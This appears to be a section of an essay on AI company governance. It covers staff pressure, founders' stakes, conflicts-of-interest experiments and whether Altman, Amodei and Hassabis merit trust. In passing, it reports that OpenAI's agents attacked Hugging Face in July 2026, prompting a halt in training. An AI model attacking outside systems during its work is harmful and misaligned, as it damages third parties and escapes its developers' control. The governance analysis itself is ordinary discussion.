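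| Google's lifelong ban on criticism, 2026 | Two leavers spoke out and dozens of staff complained | Stopped enforcing it against leavers, but left existing contracts unchanged |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | The three published a letter | Endorsed its requests and stood by the dismissals |

Publicity mattered in the quickest of these successes. Andreas Kirsch, one of the two who had resigned from DeepMind, challenged the ban on criticism in a formal disclosure in September 2026, but nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK. He then posted the clause on X on 21 October, and Google gave way nine days later.

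The companies also gave up little in these concessions. Google and OpenAI lost no sales when they dropped gagging clauses, and the drone contract was tiny by Google's standards. Staff won no concessions on the classified agreements, which gave the companies a large and powerful customer. Similarly, when Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft federal bill, it offered to change the less important powers and kept the limits on who could halt training.

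The best example of staff affecting an expensive decision is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about the model. The researchers staged no protest. Their leaders listened, at a time when another accident could have been ruinous. Staff who had warned for years about OpenAI's poor security had less success. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some left meetings with the company's leaders convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work.

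Pressure from inside may also weaken each time employees use it. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its strongest critics. Suppose that, in the company with 100 researchers, 15 of the 30 who would have refused to work on a rushed model have already resigned over smaller matters, and less worried people have replaced them. Only 15 now refuse, leaving 85 when the company needs 80. Each researcher can resign only once, but a resignation may still do some good if it alarms the public, as Coxon's did, or if the researcher goes on to strengthen a more careful competitor.

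Many employees who stay agree with their leaders. In his post, as given in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but feel they must build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger deserves credit for his frankness, but he is a senior safety researcher who knew the danger and had chosen to stay.

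Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, explained to Wiblin why staying can make sense. He expects that if Anthropic slowed down, its less careful competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. An employee who believes this will oppose a delay that would set the company back for the same reason as her chief executive, even if she owns no shares. Staff like her can stop a leader who betrays the company's strategy, but they are much less likely to notice if the strategy itself is wrong.

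Secrecy limits what the rest of the employees can do. NDTV's sources complained that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details of many projects, which made theft easy. The obvious remedy is to show each project only to the people who work on it. That protects dangerous technology from spies, but fewer employees can then recognise a reckless decision, and the company can more easily work out who reported it.

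## How much can rest on the character of a company's leaders?

Many employees who stay at an AI company trust its leaders, and Anthropic has asked its new shareholders to do the same. Its share prospectus described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. A company the founders jointly own casts 50.1% of the general vote, so Anthropic was in effect claiming that these seven people would look after the mission better than investors or outside directors could.

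### The case for relying on leaders

Written rules can't cover every new situation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's rule on dangerous models in development did not cover them, so somebody had to decide to stop training even though the rule did not require it. Leaders also make hundreds of smaller decisions that no board sees, such as whom to promote and which worrying result to check again.

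The people who know a technology best usually notice its dangers first. In the two-month example, a researcher who has trained such models for ten years is more likely to distinguish a risk reduction of 0.1 points from one of 0.01 than a trustee who must ask someone else.

Rules also give little protection against people determined to get around them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, and OpenAI's staff defied a board that had the legal right to dismiss Altman. If everyone with power at a company wants to avoid a rule, they will probably find a way, so even a good rule depends on somebody who feels bound by it.

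Founders may also resist investors better than outside directors do. A part-time director relies on managers for information and may have no following among the staff, whereas a founder can have votes, loyal employees and enough money not to fear dismissal. Anthropic's executives refused the Pentagon's terms while the government was threatening much of their business. If Altman himself had ordered two months of tests at OpenAI in 2023, the staff would probably have complained but run them.

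### The case against

Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 that she would of course do it again. According to Infobae, when asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she replied that her position was clear, and added that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, and more people with more points of view involved in decisions. This argument holds even if Altman is honest. In the same interview, she also criticised parts of the AI safety community for underestimating how well society can adapt to dangerous capabilities.

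An outsider would also have to trust the leaders of every company in the race. Suppose the outsider gives each of five leaders an 80% chance (an invented figure) of ordering the two months of tests. If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them order the tests is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Even five conscientious leaders could produce a bad result. Suppose each honestly estimates how much the tests would cut the risk, and their estimates are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 points. In the example, waiting is better for society if the tests cut the risk by more than 0.015 points, so four of them wait and the fifth releases. The public therefore gets its first model from the leader with the lowest estimate, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

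Outsiders have little evidence by which to judge leaders' character. OpenAI insists that it did not dismiss its three safety researchers for raising concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so the denial does little to settle the question.

Directors may not be much better placed. Toner said in 2024 that the chief executive was the board's main source of information about OpenAI, and that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. Shibu reports in *Former OpenAI Board Member Reveals Why She Had CEO Sam Altman Fired* that OpenAI responded by citing the outside review it had commissioned. But the finding it cited concerned the directors' motives and doesn't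 settle whether Altman had kept them properly informed.

The loyalty of Anthropic's founders to one another makes their agreement less informative, because a close group can err together. Suppose each of the seven judges a release correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If they always make the same judgment, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one founder alone. Toner sees a similar problem across the Californian technology world, where talk of machines surpassing people has become so normal that those involved forget how strange it sounds to everyone else.

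Leaders can also change, or leave. The founders' voting power can pass to successors whom nobody can assess yet.

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, raised several of these doubts in November 2025 and argued that Anthropic does not deserve trust without much stronger governance. He wrote that its leaders had given early investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier. Samin also accused the company of working privately to weaken safety laws while supporting regulation in public, and of having asked departing staff to sign secret promises not to criticise it.

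Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had said in 2024 that the company was removing those promises from its standard agreements and would not enforce them. Some employees have replied to the first charge that staying behind the frontier was a priority at the time and never a commitment. One critic objected that Samin did not separate deceit from a change of mind, and that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard of comparison. This is a fair objection to Samin's judgement of the founders' character, but it weakens his case for governance less, because a leader who sincerely changes his mind once a promise becomes hard to keep leaves the public no better protected than one who never meant it.

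### What the leaders own

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but he has invested in companies that do business with it. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine such companies, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion. His Helion stake may have been worth at least $4.1 billion by June, after the OpenAI investor Thrive Capital invested in the company. That figure comes from Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational article that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

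Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing. OpenAI and Helion made an agreement in 2024, and he testified that he was "recused from it on both sides." When OpenAI negotiated with Reddit, in which he also held shares, other people were in the room and the board was to approve the final terms. He left Helion's board in March 2026 while the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

Recusal kept Altman from signing the Helion agreement, but he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and he had vouched for the deal. OpenAI's negotiators presumably also knew about his stake in Helion. Recusal works less well when colleagues share the interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as shareholders in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement.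 Altman's Cerebras stake was small, at $3.2 million on the list shown in court.

These investments probably have little effect on any single release date, because a fall in OpenAI's value would not cost Altman anything directly. They matter more for how fast OpenAI expands, because Helion gains if OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and a more cautious company would need less.

Anthropic's seven founders each own between 231 million and 244 million shares in the company they run, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Each stake was worth $22 billion to $24 billion at the end of the first trading day. All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If a two-month delay lowered the share price by 1 per cent, Dario Amodei's stake would lose about $234 million. If he keeps the pledge, he would bear only $47 million of that loss and still have more than $4.6 billion.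 It is hard to believe that this loss would determine whether he chose to delay.

Anthropic describes its founders' 80% giving pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Four weeks later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion. The increase came from the share price, so the founders, like staff who have pledged shares, have a charitable reason to want the price to rise. The founders may also have a reason to give slowly, because any of them who sells too many shares loses a place in the company that holds their joint vote. It is unclear whether gifts count toward that limit.

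Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. It declined to comment when Reuters reported on the filing in September.

### What experiments show about conflicts of interest

Psychologists have found that having a stake in an outcome can change what an honest person believes. This effect is subtler than what most people who worry about these stakes imagine, which is a leader who knows the risk is high and hides it.

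In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment with 94 pairs of students. One student in each pair played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same case file, guessed what a judge had awarded and then tried to settle. An accurate guess earned a bonus, so they had a reason to be objective. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, the two guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Knowing their side seems to have changed how the students read the evidence.

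Incentives can bias experts' judgment too. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company under review had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm.

These studies are a poor guide to the size of the effects at AI companies, because the students bargained over a few dollars and the auditors only imagined their client. A chief executive has far more to gain, but also a reputation to lose and expert staff who can object. The direction of the effects is probably the same, because an AI company's leaders know which side they are on before they see any test result. They also get less correction than litigants, who eventually hear a judge's ruling. A leader who wrongly puts the risk reduction at 0.01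 points may never find out.

The same bias can push safety researchers' estimates up. A chief executive could honestly estimate 0.01 and a safety team 0.1 from the same results. If so, choosing honest leaders would not be enough to get an unbiased estimate.

### When is trust reasonable?

Outsiders cannot observe character directly, but they can look for conduct that an untrustworthy leader would find hard to imitate.

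Costly choices are the most familiar evidence of a leader's character. Amodei's best example is refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic also told investors that it had given up "commercially attractive" image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety, but that choice is less convincing because it also helped the company concentrate on a very profitable business. Altman's best example is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, though another accident would have seriously harmed the company. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spent years seeking more independence from Google but stayed when the talks failed. There is no well-documented case of him holding back an important product at a large cost to Google.

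It is also reassuring when leaders do in private what they promise in public. Altman faces the most serious allegations of failing to do this. In late 2022 he reportedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, thought the investigation mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious. He also repeats its account of a call after Altman's dismissal. When directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, he reportedly answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this.

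Some colleagues judge Altman less harshly. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, told The New Yorker that he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but got caught up in his self-belief, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report* (2026). Others said his accusers wanted his job. Yoon's account is hardly more reassuring, though, because a leader who believes his own sales pitch will sound sincere to any board that questions him.

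Amodei's record is mixed. He puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and in September he wrote that AI which improves itself "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But Wiblin objects that Anthropic was privately circulating a bill that would have made such work very hard to stop. Hassabis once obtained a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. He later helped announce the end of Google's pledge on weapons, though he made that change openly. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment. Google said it was keeping its commitments and had called the first release experimental.

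Leaders who can be trusted should also accept being overruled. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that the board's power to fire him was important. Five months later the board fired him, and he organised his return. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says it has since met no resistance to its requests for delay, but how much those delays cost the company is unknown. Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making decisions about the technology. Within a year he and his co-founders had arranged to keep a majority of Anthropic's general vote. They can reply that the votes would otherwise have gone to investors. One AI safety researcher has suggested an easy test, which is for Amodei to tell his staff now that he would not fight a board that tried to remove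 him, and that they shouldn't either. There is no public sign that he has done so.

Hassabis's position is different because Google can overrule him at any time. This protects the public only if Google's executives are more careful than he is, but they have stronger reasons than he does to want the next product released.

Finally, a leader can let outsiders check the company's work. Amodei has gone furthest, by giving up Anthropic's right to block METR's reports. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access than Altman promised, and Google DeepMind has shown no public sign of a similar arrangement. On this evidence, Amodei has earned somewhat more trust than Altman, and Hassabis is hard to judge separately from his employer. But there is still no public case of any of the three letting someone else stop him from doing something he badly wanted to do.

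### How structures and people depend on each other

A company's structure influences who gets power and what they know. Anthropic's trustees choose directors whom investors might not have chosen, and OpenAI's agreement with California led to a seat for an AI safety researcher. Somebody still has to use these powers. Any OpenAI director could have asked for the paperwork on the safety panel in 2022, but Toner was the one who did. Anthropic's trustees were slow to appoint their first director.

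Mira Murati's conduct shows how a governance structure can fail when one position lacks the right person. She told The New Yorker, "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield," but as OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, she tried to bring back Sam Altman, whom she had helped to accuse.

A procedure can also improve an honest leader's judgement. In a follow-up to the motorcycle experiment, the researchers asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who made no list. An AI company could similarly require its chief executive to write down the best case for waiting before every major release, and its safety team to record a risk estimate before learning the planned date. Neither step would restrain a chief executive who has already decided and treats the exercise as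 a formality.

Records of this kind would also give outsiders better evidence of character. Suppose a careful leader overrides the safety team's advice on one release in ten and a careless one on half of them (the rates are invented). Over ten releases, the careful leader would have at most one override about 74% of the time, and the careless one about 1% of the time. An outsider could therefore distinguish the two fairly well from ten honestly recorded decisions, but only if the records reached someone outside the leader's control and the safety team gave the same advice it would give if nobody were counting overrides.
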